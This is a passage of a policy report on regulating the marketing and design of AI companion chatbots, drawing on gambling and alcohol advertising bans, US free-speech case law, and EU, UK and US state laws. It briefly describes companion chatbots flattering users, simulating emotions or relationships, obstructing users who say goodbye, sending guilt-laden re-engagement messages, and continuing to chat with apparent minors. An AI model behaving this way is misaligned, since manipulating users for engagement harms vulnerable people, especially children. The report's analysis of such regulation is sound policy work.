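People already harmed by gambling appear to be especially susceptible to its advertising. In surveys, they are more likely than other gamblers to say that advertisements and bonus offers prompt them to place unplanned bets. Companies also have more reason to contact them, because they lose the most. Similarly, a review of 11 studies, described by Public Health Scotland, found that heavy drinkers and people with alcohol use disorders may respond more strongly to alcohol marketing, and some people in recovery said the marketing made stopping harder.

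### Gambling bans in four countries

Several European governments have restricted gambling advertising much more than alcohol advertising. The table shows simple trends, because none of these countries has a convincing estimate of what would have happened without the rules.

| Country | Main restrictions | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Nearly all advertising and sponsorship, from 2019 | Total stakes rose from about €107 billion in 2018 to about €147 billion in 2023 |
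| Spain | Broadcast advertisements only between 1 and 5 a.m.; no shirt sponsorship, from 2021 | Online gambling revenue fell by about 4% in 2021, then rose by about half by 2023 |
| Belgium | Television, radio, print, posters and social media, from July 2023; stadiums from 2025 | Some sponsors replaced betting brands with sports-news brands |
| Netherlands | Television, radio, print and outdoor advertising, from July 2023; sports sponsorship from July 2025 | Licensed sites kept most players but only about half the money |

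The Italian and Spanish figures show that gambling can grow quickly under tight restrictions, but not that the restrictions failed. The pandemic pushed gamblers online, and gambling might have grown even faster with advertising. The Italian figures for stakes also count money again each time people re-bet their winnings.

Companies found ways round these rules too. Italian clubs signed sponsorship deals with sports-news sites that share a bookmaker's name. Spain's Supreme Court struck down several of the country's restrictions in 2024, including the ban on offers to new customers, because they lacked a proper basis in legislation. A government that wants such rules to last should put them in a statute rather than a decree.

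The Dutch rules still let gambling companies advertise online if they can show that at least 95% of the people they reach are 24 or older, which is an unusually strict threshold. A campaign that just met it with 8 million viewers would reach at most 400,000 people under 24, and probably far fewer minors. The threshold works only where the advertiser has reliable data on age, which tends to favour large platforms.

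### Britain and Australia

Britain relies on industry promises and advertising codes. Since 2019, bookmakers have agreed not to advertise on television during live sport before 9 p.m., or in the five minutes before and after it, except for horse and greyhound racing. The industry reported that children saw 97% fewer betting advertisements in those periods. But the agreement doesn't cover logos on shirts and pitchside boards. University of Bristol researchers counted about 11,000 gambling messages across television, radio and social media on the opening weekend of the 2023 Premier League season, and about 29,000 a year later.

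Nearly all the 2022 World Cup matches finished before 9 p.m. in Britain, so betting commercials on ITV should have run only before and after play. If those commercials caused the extra betting that the Sheffield researchers found, removing commercials from the match itself is not enough to prevent it. Premier League clubs have also agreed to drop gambling sponsors from the front of their shirts starting in the 2026–27 season, but they may keep them on the sleeves.

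In October 2022, the British code changed its test for gambling advertisements from whether they appealed more to under-18s than to adults to whether they are likely to appeal strongly to under-18s, regardless of their appeal to adults. This keeps most famous footballers out of betting advertisements. The new test is an improvement because broad popularity no longer exempts an advertisement, though advertisements with weaker appeal to under-18s still pass.

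In Australia, a parliamentary inquiry recommended in June 2023 that the government phase out all online gambling advertising over three years. In 2024 the government considered a narrower plan to cap the number of gambling advertisements on television per hour and ban them around live sport, but it had not passed a law by the May 2025 election. Television companies and sports leagues, which depend on gambling money, argued that a full ban would hurt them.

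### Movement to unlicensed operators

Gambling companies' main argument against advertising bans is that customers will move to unlicensed sites, which pay no tax and ignore safety rules. Advertising does help people recognise licensed brands, and unlicensed sites that ignore a ban can keep advertising.

The Dutch figures are the most informative. The regulator estimated in 2025 that more than 90% of online gamblers used licensed sites, but that those sites accounted for only about half of the money lost. If 10% of gamblers lost the other half, they lost nine times as much on average as gamblers on licensed sites, which suggests that the people who most needed protection had left the licensed market.

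The advertising ban may not be why heavy gamblers left licensed sites. The Netherlands also tightened deposit limits in October 2024 and raised gambling tax in January 2025, and a heavy gambler who reaches a deposit limit has an obvious reason to gamble elsewhere. Someone losing thousands of euros a month probably doesn't need advertising to find a casino either. Their departure is therefore better evidence of what strict limits on use can do than of what advertising rules do.

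NIHR ARC GM, a health research partnership in Greater Manchester, found only limited evidence on restricting outdoor advertising for alcohol and gambling, so the size of both the benefit and the drift to unlicensed sellers is uncertain. A government can reduce this drift by acting against those sellers' advertisements, websites and payment providers. Lithuania, for example, blocks websites that advertise alcohol illegally.

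### Britain's rules on food advertising online

Britain's newest restrictions cover what the law calls "less healthy" food and drink, such as sweets, crisps and sugary soft drinks. Since 5 January 2026, companies may not advertise these products on television before 9 p.m. or pay to advertise them online at any hour. The online rule applies whatever the audience, so nobody has to estimate how many children saw a video. It covers payments to influencers but leaves companies free to post on their own websites and accounts. Businesses with fewer than 250 employees are exempt, and a large company may still advertise its brand if it doesn't show an identifiable less healthy product. The brand exemption allows the kind of advertising that weakened the French alcohol law. It is too early to know how the rules have affected what children eat, but they are a useful model because they separate paid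 promotion, which is fairly easy to define, from everything else a company publishes online.

### Which designs have the best support

The best-supported design for protecting minors is a statutory ban that covers nearly all paid channels and that a regulator actively enforces. The evidence is the fall in teenage drunkenness in Lithuania, though that case is complicated, and the tobacco studies that found bigger effects on starting than on quitting. The benefit is likely to be modest, and the alcohol and gambling record gives little reason to expect a large fall in total use among adults.

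There is less evidence for limits on direct messages to existing customers, but it is of a better type because the Australian trial assigned people at random. These limits also cause other customers little inconvenience, since anyone who wants the offers can ask for them. Requiring companies to get consent first would probably do more than a right to opt out, which the people most at risk may never use.

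Some experiments support content rules, mainly for young people, and lists of permitted content leave fewer loopholes than vague prohibitions. Banning advertising in one or two channels clearly reduces how much of it people notice there, as it did in Ireland, but there is little evidence that it changes their behaviour. Support is weakest for voluntary codes and for audience thresholds that allow advertising even when a sizeable share of the audience is underage. Their main flaw is that most of the advertising minors see can comply with them.

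## Whether free-speech law would allow the restrictions

A statutory ban covering nearly all paid channels has the best record of protecting minors, but American courts would probably strike down such a ban on AI companion advertising. The First Amendment protects truthful advertising for lawful products, including harmful ones, and governments must justify restrictions with evidence. A narrow ban on advertising companions to minors could survive. European governments have much more freedom to restrict advertising, though their existing laws don't fit companions very well.

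### The four steps

Commercial speech, which in US law means speech proposing a transaction, gets less protection than political or artistic speech. The Supreme Court denied it any protection in 1942 and began to protect it only in the 1970s. After the energy crisis of 1973, New York ordered electric utilities to stop advertising, and one of them, Central Hudson, sued. The Court ruled for the company in 1980 and set out a four-step test that courts still use. The Free Speech Center's *Central Hudson Gas and Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* explains the steps.

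1. The advertisement must concern a lawful activity and must not be misleading. Otherwise it has no protection.
2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not go further than the interest requires.

The advertiser has to satisfy the first step and the government the other three. New York's total ban failed the fourth step because it also stopped Central Hudson from promoting equipment that would save energy, such as heat pumps. A comprehensive ban on companion advertising would have the same flaw, because it would stop the maker of Flourish from advertising that the wellness companion never tried to keep users from leaving.

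The Court later made the third step harder for governments and the fourth easier. In *Rubin v. Coors Brewing* (1995), a case about a ban on printing alcohol content on beer labels, it held that a government must show that the harms are real and that its rule "will in fact alleviate them to a material degree". On the fourth step, it now requires only a reasonable fit between the rule and its purpose, not the least restrictive rule possible. But the Free Speech Center notes that the Court has used the reasonable-fit standard more often to overturn restrictions than to uphold them.

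### How the vice cases shaped the test

*Posadas* (1986) was governments' greatest success in defending advertising restrictions. Puerto Rico had legalised casinos but forbidden them to advertise to its own residents, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban 5–4. The majority accepted the legislature's belief that advertising would make residents gamble more. It also reasoned that a government with the power to ban casinos must have the lesser power to ban advertisements for them.

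Ten years later, in *44 Liquormart*, the Court turned against that reasoning. Rhode Island had banned advertising liquor prices, hoping that drinkers who couldn't compare prices would pay more and drink less. All nine justices voted to strike down the ban, though for different reasons. Justice Stevens, writing for four of them, rejected any special rule for vice, because a legislature could call almost any product that threatens health or morals a vice. The state had little evidence that its ban reduced drinking, and it could have raised taxes or run an education campaign instead. Proving premise 3 would therefore help a state show that companions do harm, but it wouldn't lower the legal standard for restricting their advertising.

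*Greater New Orleans Broadcasting* (1999) concerned a federal ban on broadcast advertising for private casinos, which applied even where the casinos were legal. Tribal casinos and state lotteries could still advertise. The Court held unanimously that the government could not enforce the ban against Louisiana broadcasters, partly because the exemptions undermined its purpose. The justices also thought that much casino advertising might only move gamblers from one casino to another. Companion companies could make both arguments. A ban that exempted general assistants would leave OpenAI free to advertise ChatGPT, which some people use as a companion. Nobody has measured how many people start using companion apps because of advertisements and how many only switch from a rival app.

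The most important case on protecting children from advertising is *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001). Massachusetts had banned outdoor advertising of cigars and smokeless tobacco within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. The Court accepted, based on studies, that tobacco advertising encourages young people to use tobacco, so the ban passed the third step. It failed the fourth because it would have covered roughly 90% of the land in Boston, Worcester and Springfield, leaving companies few places to advertise to adults. The Court also struck down a rule that shops must place tobacco advertisements at least five feet above the floor, noting that children could still see them by looking up.

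In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to tailor their sales pitches to doctors, while letting others use the same records for other purposes. The Court objected that the law singled out particular speakers and a particular message, and said a state can't silence marketing because it persuades people. That reasoning is a problem for a rule that would stop companies from using what users confide to choose which ads to show them in chat. A state would be on safer legal ground if it limited nearly all uses of the conversations, as medical privacy law does for health records, rather than only their use in marketing.

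Some of the main tight limits on American tobacco marketing never had to pass this test. Courts upheld the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising before the Supreme Court began protecting commercial speech. The companies gave up billboard and cartoon advertising by contract in the 1998 settlement. State attorneys general who sue a companion company could seek similar promises in a settlement.

### Applying the test to two bans and a warning

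The table gives the likely result at each step for three rules, assuming that minors may lawfully use companions and that the advertisements are truthful.

| Step | Ban on advertising aimed at minors | Ban in all paid online channels | Compulsory warning in advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lawful and not misleading | Advertisement protected | Advertisement protected | Advertisement protected |
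| 2. Substantial interest | Yes: children's health | Yes: health, but not disapproval of the relationships | Yes: informing buyers |
| 3. Directly advances it | Arguable | Doubtful | Likely for informing people; doubtful for changing use |
| 4. Reasonable fit | Good if platforms can identify adults | Poor | Good if short and accurate |
| Likely result | Could survive | Would probably fail | Depends on the wording |

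A state's defence of a ban on advertising to minors would be weakest at the third step. The state could cite the Linky advertisements that the UK's Advertising Standards Authority found in children's games, the conversations described in the lawsuits, and research linking bans on tobacco advertising with fewer people starting to smoke. Courts let governments rely on common sense and studies from elsewhere, but a company would reply that companions differ from cigarettes and that no study shows companion advertising makes teenagers use companions. Massachusetts had research on tobacco itself. Even one good study of companion advertising would make a state's case much stronger.

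The fourth step should be easier to satisfy online than it was in Boston. If platforms were allowed to show companion advertisements only to users they had confirmed were adults, and they could confirm 90% of adults, companies would lose a tenth of their adult audience. The Massachusetts rule closed about nine-tenths of the land in three cities to outdoor tobacco advertising. A strict audience threshold would be riskier in media without age data, because it could keep the advertisements from many adults. A ban on any advertisement that appeals to minors would be riskier for the same reason, since many adults also like things that appeal to minors, such as anime characters.

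A ban on advertising AI companions in all paid online channels would be hard to defend at both the third and fourth steps. Trials have found almost no average harm to adults from light use, so a state would struggle to prove that adults are better off not seeing the ads. It would also have to explain why it hadn't first tried an age limit, a design rule or a tax.

Free-speech law doesn't protect deceptive advertising. A state can ban invented testimonials and false claims that an app treats depression. Vaguer promises are harder to judge. Replika's "you'll always have someone to talk to" might be ordinary sales talk, but users could take it literally, and Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a companion can come close to disappearing.

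### Compulsory warnings

Governments have more freedom to require information in advertisements than to prohibit it. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. A state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Several appeal courts also allow such requirements for other purposes, such as public health. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply this looser standard to notices about abortion that California required pregnancy clinics to post, but said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

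Courts have disagreed about how the standard applies to tobacco. In 2012 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down graphic cigarette warnings, including a picture of a man smoking through a hole in his throat. The court thought the images were meant more to provoke emotion than to inform, so it applied the *Central Hudson* test instead and found no good evidence that they would reduce smoking. The Food and Drug Administration then produced eleven new warnings, each pairing a factual sentence with a realistic picture. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in March 2024 that these met the *Zauderer* standard because a picture can be factual and still upset people. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A Texas judge postponed the warnings again in January 2025 because the agency had probably exceeded its powers under the statute, not because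 of free speech.

Warnings about social media have done worse in court so far. Colorado required platforms to give users under 18 information about "the impact of social media on the developing brain" and on their health. Judge William Martínez blocked the requirement in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). He found that the looser standard did not apply and used strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, which laws rarely pass, according to the law professor Eric Goldman in *Colorado’s Mandatory Social Media “Warning Labels” Are Unconstitutional* (2025).

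NetChoice, the trade association that brought the Colorado case, has also challenged warning laws in Minnesota, California and New York. It told the Minnesota court that the state's law turns companies into "mouthpieces" for the state, according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it, according to EconoTimes' *NetChoice Challenges New York’s Social Media Warning Law Before 2027 Start* (2026). New York has since amended the law to prescribe the warning's wording and to cover only platforms with certain feeds, autoplay or infinite scroll (Inside Privacy, 2026). Prescribed wording makes it easier for a court to check whether each statement is true.

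A warning in a companion advertisement would be closer to the Ohio lawyers' case than these labels are, because it would correct or complete a sales pitch instead of interrupting people using a service. "This character is software, not a person" would almost certainly pass. "AI companions cause loneliness" should fail, because the trials don't support it. A warning that some users find it hard to stop using companions is probably true, but a state would want better evidence than interviews and forum posts before defending it in court.

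### When the product produces words

Free-speech law protects beer advertisements even though beer isn't speech, so it also protects advertisements for AI companions, whether or not a chatbot's output counts as speech. That question matters more when a state wants to restrict the messages a companion sends or bar minors from using the product.

The best-known ruling on chatbot output is from May 2025, in the lawsuit Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI's developer after her son's death. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech" and that she was not prepared to hold that they were. But she found that the company could invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to the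 Free Speech Center.

The ruling included the words "at this stage", as Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, so the judge was free to decide otherwise later. The case settled before she could. Her decision doesn't bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it.

Critics think the judge was wrong. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls the possibility that a chatbot's replies aren't speech surprising and unfortunate. FIRE, a free-speech group, argued in a brief that the ruling broke with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. An interviewee in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* said that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could forbid chatbots from recognising more than two genders or taking one side on marriage. That is a strong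 reason to protect much of what chatbots produce, but a weaker reason to protect every technique for keeping people in a conversation.

Optimising a companion for engagement might weaken a company's claim to free-speech protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts according to its own standards, but left open whether this is also true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. A chatbot trained to produce whatever makes people write back is somewhat like such a feed. Companies would reply that they also shape a character's personality and values, and that on some apps a user wrote the character.

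The distinction affects re-engagement messages most. When Replika offers to unblur a picture if the user subscribes, it is proposing a sale, so the *Central Hudson* test should apply. A notification that says "I miss you" doesn't openly propose a sale. A company could argue that the message is part of a fictional relationship and deserves the same full protection as a novel. A court that agreed would probably strike down a rule against affectionate messages.

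Rules based on consent avoid much of this difficulty. In *Rowan* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop a company from sending them mail, and in 2004 an appeals court upheld the national do-not-call list for telemarketers. A state could require companion companies to respect a user's request for no unprompted messages, whatever the messages say. The Australian gambling trial suggests that such a rule could reduce harm, and people who like the messages could still receive them. Requiring consent in advance would protect more people, but is legally less certain because it would also block messages to people who have not objected.

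### If minors could not lawfully use companions

Free-speech law doesn't protect advertisements for illegal transactions, so the government can ban them without proving anything about their effects. If a state validly banned companies from supplying AI companions to minors, it could then ban advertisements offering companions to minors much more easily. A company's own age limit wouldn't be enough, because breaking an app's terms of use isn't normally a crime.

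California had no such ban when it forbade firearm advertisements that seemed attractive to minors, because it let minors use guns under adult supervision. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the advertising law in 2023, partly because the advertisements concerned something minors could lawfully do.

If supplying AI companions to minors were illegal, advertisements shown only to teenagers' accounts would be easy to ban, but a ban on advertisements seen by people of all ages would still have to pass the other steps of the test. Massachusetts lost *Lorillard* even though it already prohibited tobacco sales to children. That prohibition did not settle the case because adults could lawfully buy the cigars advertised on the billboards.

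A ban on supplying companions to minors would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, holding that games are speech and that a state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. If a companion's output is speech, a ban on friendly, non-sexual chat could fail for the same reason. If it isn't speech, the state would need to show little more than that the ban is reasonable.

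Sexual AI companions are different because states may restrict minors' access to sexual material that adults have a right to see. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which is much easier to pass than strict scrutiny, because it found that the law burdened adults only incidentally. A state could probably require similar checks for an app like Candy AI and ban sexual advertisements that promote it to minors.

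Opponents feared that courts would apply the decision beyond pornography. Mike Masnick says on his site, Techdirt, that this is now happening. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit revived an Ohio law requiring parental consent for children under 16 to use social media (Bloomberg Government, *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio’s Social Media Limits for Minors*, 2026). In July the Supreme Court let Texas keep enforcing its age rules for app stores during an appeal, according to Inside Privacy. The Court didn't decide whether the Texas rules are constitutional, and the Ohio ruling depended partly on whether NetChoice was the right party to bring the suit.

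Other courts have blocked limits on how platforms work. A judge stopped Arkansas from enforcing a ban on features that companies know can be harmful, finding that it restricted too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law, *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech*, 2025). Another judge blocked Virginia's daily time limit for minors in February 2026 (DLA Piper, *Virginia's social media time‑limit law for minors blocked*, 2026). NetChoice has also sued over New York's SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*, 2026).

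A court has mostly avoided the free-speech question in one AI case. xAI challenged a Minnesota law against AI tools that create nude images of real people. The law sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. In September 2026, a judge refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI has appealed.

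The closest case on advertising to minors concerns H.B. 18, a Texas law that took effect in September 2024. The law forbids social media platforms to show minors targeted advertisements without a parent's consent. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to stop advertisers from targeting known minors with products that are illegal for them. If Texas made AI companions illegal for minors, the second rule would already cover companion advertisements on those platforms.

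A district court held that both rules failed strict scrutiny. In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit set aside the orders blocking the rules, because the plaintiffs weren't the companies the rules regulate and hadn't shown that platforms were likely to censor them. Judge Douglas (2026), in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, did not decide whether the rules are constitutional. A platform or companion company that had to obey such a rule could more easily get a court to decide that question.

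The case also shows the danger of drafting a rule too broadly. H.B. 18 doesn't define targeted advertising, and one party, an agency that makes public-service campaigns, had stopped seeking grants for work with young people. A rule limited to paid promotion of companion products would give a court much less reason to worry about advertisements on preventing drug abuse or gun violence.

### What European law already covers

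European courts also protect commercial speech, but they ask whether a restriction is proportionate and give governments more benefit of the doubt. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights upheld fines on French magazines for showing a racing driver with tobacco logos. The judges did not require proof that the advertising ban had reduced smoking. They thought it enough that the pictures could encourage people, especially the young, to smoke, whereas an American government would have to prove much more.

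The EU's harder problem is whether it has the power to act. Its court annulled the first tobacco advertising directive in 2000 because the directive relied on the EU's power to harmonise rules to help trade between its members, and banning posters and branded ashtrays did little for trade. The 2003 directive therefore left posters to national governments. An EU-wide rule on online advertising would be easier to justify because online advertisements constantly cross borders.

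The Digital Services Act already bars online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. TikTok therefore may not choose a companion advertisement for a 15-year-old based on viewing history that suggests she is lonely, but it may still show her one beside an anime video that anyone can watch. The rule covers only services that spread users' content to the public, so it would miss many advertisements inside single-player games, where an advertisement for Linky reached the profile of a child in Britain.

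A rule that depends on knowing a user's age also rewards companies for not finding out. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, and a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris tested three chatbots. When a tester gave an age below the limit, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI refused the account but accepted the same email address with an older age. Both kept chatting when the tester later hinted at being younger. Replika blocked the address, and it asked the tester to confirm their age after similar hints.

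The AI Act prohibits systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only if the system distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the developer meant to manipulate anyone. These rules govern what the chatbot does more than how a company advertises it, so they are most relevant to re-engagement messages and replies to users who say goodbye.

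BEUC and the clinic argue that companions could break both prohibitions, but they see two large gaps. First, loneliness and grief aren't among the listed vulnerabilities, though many companion companies appeal to them. Second, the European Commission's guidelines accept that psychological harm can count, but their examples suggest that "significant" harm means something like dependency that could lead to self-harm, so manipulation that makes someone lose an hour's sleep every night might not qualify.

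Unfair-practices law deals with marketing more directly. It bans misleading claims, false claims that a product cures illness, fake reviews, and advertisements that directly urge children to buy something. BEUC and the clinic think it could cover slogans that give software human qualities, such as Character.AI's old promise of "AI that feels alive". When a company targets an especially vulnerable group, a court judges the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. Otherwise the standard is a reasonably well-informed consumer, which BEUC and the clinic consider a poor description of someone attached to a chatbot. Both also say the law handles manipulative design badly.

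They want the proposed Digital Fairness Act to fill these gaps by banning addictive features, exploitative personalisation and AI that impersonates licensed professionals. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments must then agree on a text, and companies usually get time to comply after that, so the Act is unlikely to affect companion marketing for several years.

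### Britain's powers

The UK can already act against much of this marketing. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for unfair commercial practices without going to court first. British law also recognises that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, as well as their age or health. Those circumstances could include a recent bereavement, which the EU's AI Act doesn't clearly cover. The authority would still have to show that a practice was unfair, so this power isn't a general ban on advertising AI companions.

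Parliament could pass a general ban on paid online advertising for AI companions, as it did for less healthy food. Companies could challenge the ban under the Human Rights Act, which protects commercial speech but allows proportionate limits. In 2004 the High Court rejected such a challenge to tight restrictions on tobacco advertising in shops. A ban on advertising companions to adults would be harder to defend because the evidence of harm is much weaker. But British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament. They can only declare it incompatible with human rights and leave Parliament to decide whether to change it.

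## What the laws on companions already do, and the alternatives to marketing limits

Premise 6 also requires that marketing restrictions add something that other measures do not. Most of the chatbot laws that American states have passed since 2025 control who may use a companion or how it may behave, and a few control the advertisements shown inside conversations. California and New York have the most comprehensive laws, but neither limits advertising for companions themselves, so a marketing limit would be new in both states. For minors, however, both states will soon forbid much of the behaviour that makes companions risky, so an advertising rule would add less.

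### What counts as a companion in law

California's first companion law, SB 243 of October 2025, defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the definition covers chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts customer-service bots, workplace tools and some video-game characters. ChatGPT probably qualifies regardless of how OpenAI markets it, because people already use it for company.

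New York's definition is even broader. Its new law, S9051-B, covers any generative AI that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" (New York State Senate, 2026). A chatbot for customer service or technical help is exempt only if it can't discuss anything else. The Business Council of New York State objected that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*).

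A broad definition of a companion suits some rules better than others. A rule against sexual chat with children should cover ChatGPT as well as Replika. An advertising ban with the same scope would stop OpenAI from advertising help with spreadsheets, so lawmakers can't simply use existing definitions for a marketing limit.

### Who may use a companion

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lets minors use chatbots but bans companies from offering them any of 12 "unsafe" features. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human or has emotions, imply that it has a personal relationship with them, flatter them, or ask unprompted questions about their feelings. It also may not use personal information the minor shared more than 12 hours earlier. A chatbot that follows these rules is hardly a companion, so the law works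 much like a ban on companions for minors.

The law also affects adults, because a company must check a user's age before offering any of these features and can't accept a user's own word that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method, including one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company, and it must delete the information afterwards. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

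Only one of the 12 features mentions engagement, and it covers replies that "optimize user engagement" at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company could therefore still choose the replies that keep a 15-year-old talking longest, if those replies broke none of the other rules.

Several of the rules are vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, told LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. If a girl tells a chatbot she failed an exam and it asks how she feels, the question might count as a direct response or as an unsolicited question about her emotions. Companies may avoid the problem by making their chatbots colder towards teenagers than lawmakers intended.

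The federal GUARD Act, which is not yet law, would ban AI companions for minors. It would also make it a crime for a company's chatbot to engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. Civil-liberties groups have called the bill's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* (2025) records that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 and that it went onto the Senate's calendar on 11 May.

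Other federal bills are unsettled. The House passed a package of children's online safety measures in June, but differences with the Senate's versions left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four rival bills, some of them on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Congress could also weaken existing protections, because a Senate draft from September would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

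China began enforcing national rules on human-like AI services in July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 required a guardian's consent before a minor could use a service for emotional companionship. It also required services to remind users, including adults, to pause after two hours of continuous use. Services had to offer an easy way to leave and could not obstruct it. Many of the goodbye replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded would probably have broken the rule against obstruction.

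### How a companion may behave

California's second companion law, SB 1119, is mostly about design. The governor signed it in September 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), lets minors use companions but requires four default settings that only a parent can change:

- the chatbot doesn't carry memories from one conversation to the next, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over
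- push notifications are off
- a single session lasts at most one hour
- total chat time is at most two hours a day.

Character.AI says its average active user spends two hours a day on the platform, which is also the legal limit for a child.

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from discouraging breaks, simulating romantic interest in a child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The companion must not ask for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". A character who says she will leave unless the child buys her a present would clearly break this rule, but a shop that sells coins for raising a character's "intimacy" might not if the character never mentions the shop.

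The law differs in several ways from the bill that the Assembly committee analysed in July.

| Subject | July version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Product advertisements in a child's chat | Forbidden | Allowed if labelled, suitable for the child's age and chosen without profiling |
| Push notifications | Off during certain hours | Off at all hours unless a parent allows them |
| Flattery | No validation that serves engagement and is likely to impair the child's judgement | No praise "disproportionate to the context" |
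| Independent audits | Every year | Every two years, with the first due by 2029; smaller companies exempt until 2032 |

The change on notifications made the law stricter, and the Australian trial of gambling messages gives good support for it. The flattery rule no longer mentions engagement, so a prosecutor needn't show what the flattery was for. But a company could obey the rule and still train its chatbot on whatever brings children back.

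The audit exemption for companies with annual revenue below $500 million is a serious weakness. Character.AI's August revenue was equivalent to about $64 million a year, and most dedicated companion apps are smaller. Meta and OpenAI will have to hire auditors, while companies that make only companion apps can wait until 2032. The exemption does address a reasonable complaint from the American Innovators Network, an industry group, that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups.

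Fines may matter more than audits to small companies. California can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could bring a fine of up to $50 million, which is more than nine months of Character.AI's revenue. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue.

California's laws protect adults much less than children. SB 243 requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. It doesn't restrict the notifications companies send to adults or what a companion may say when an adult tries to leave. Adults whose age the company hasn't established get the child's version, including the two-hour limit.

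Other states have targeted particular engagement features. Colorado prohibits points or rewards at unpredictable intervals to encourage engagement, according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) would go further by having the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ban nearly all notifications to minors, rewards for time spent, messages that the user didn't prompt, and typing bubbles that imitate a person. An inspector can check compliance with a ban on listed features by opening the app, which isn't possible with a general rule on engagement optimisation.

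### Advertisements inside the conversation

Utah's HB 452, passed in 2025, covers only mental-health chatbots. The chatbot must label any advertisement and disclose any sponsorship. The company may not use what a person writes to choose which products to advertise to them or how to present the advertisement, but it may use the conversation to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself. A company could therefore offer its own paid tier when the user seems upset, a tactic campaigners accused Replika of using.

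California's SB 1119 forbids companies to target a child with advertisements based on personal information from the chat. It allows advertisements based on the child's age, approximate location and device, or on an interest in goods or services that the child expressed in that session. The app may show a labelled shoe advertisement to a 14-year-old who says she wants new running shoes, but if she says only that she feels ugly, it may not use that to sell her cosmetics. This line seems sensible, though a company might argue that a question about make-up already expresses an interest.

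The Youth AI Privacy Act is based partly on the worry that chatbots could put advertisements in their replies, where minors would struggle to recognise them. ITIF, which opposes both this bill and the CHATBOT Act, says the first would ban all advertising on chatbots and the second would ban only targeted advertising.

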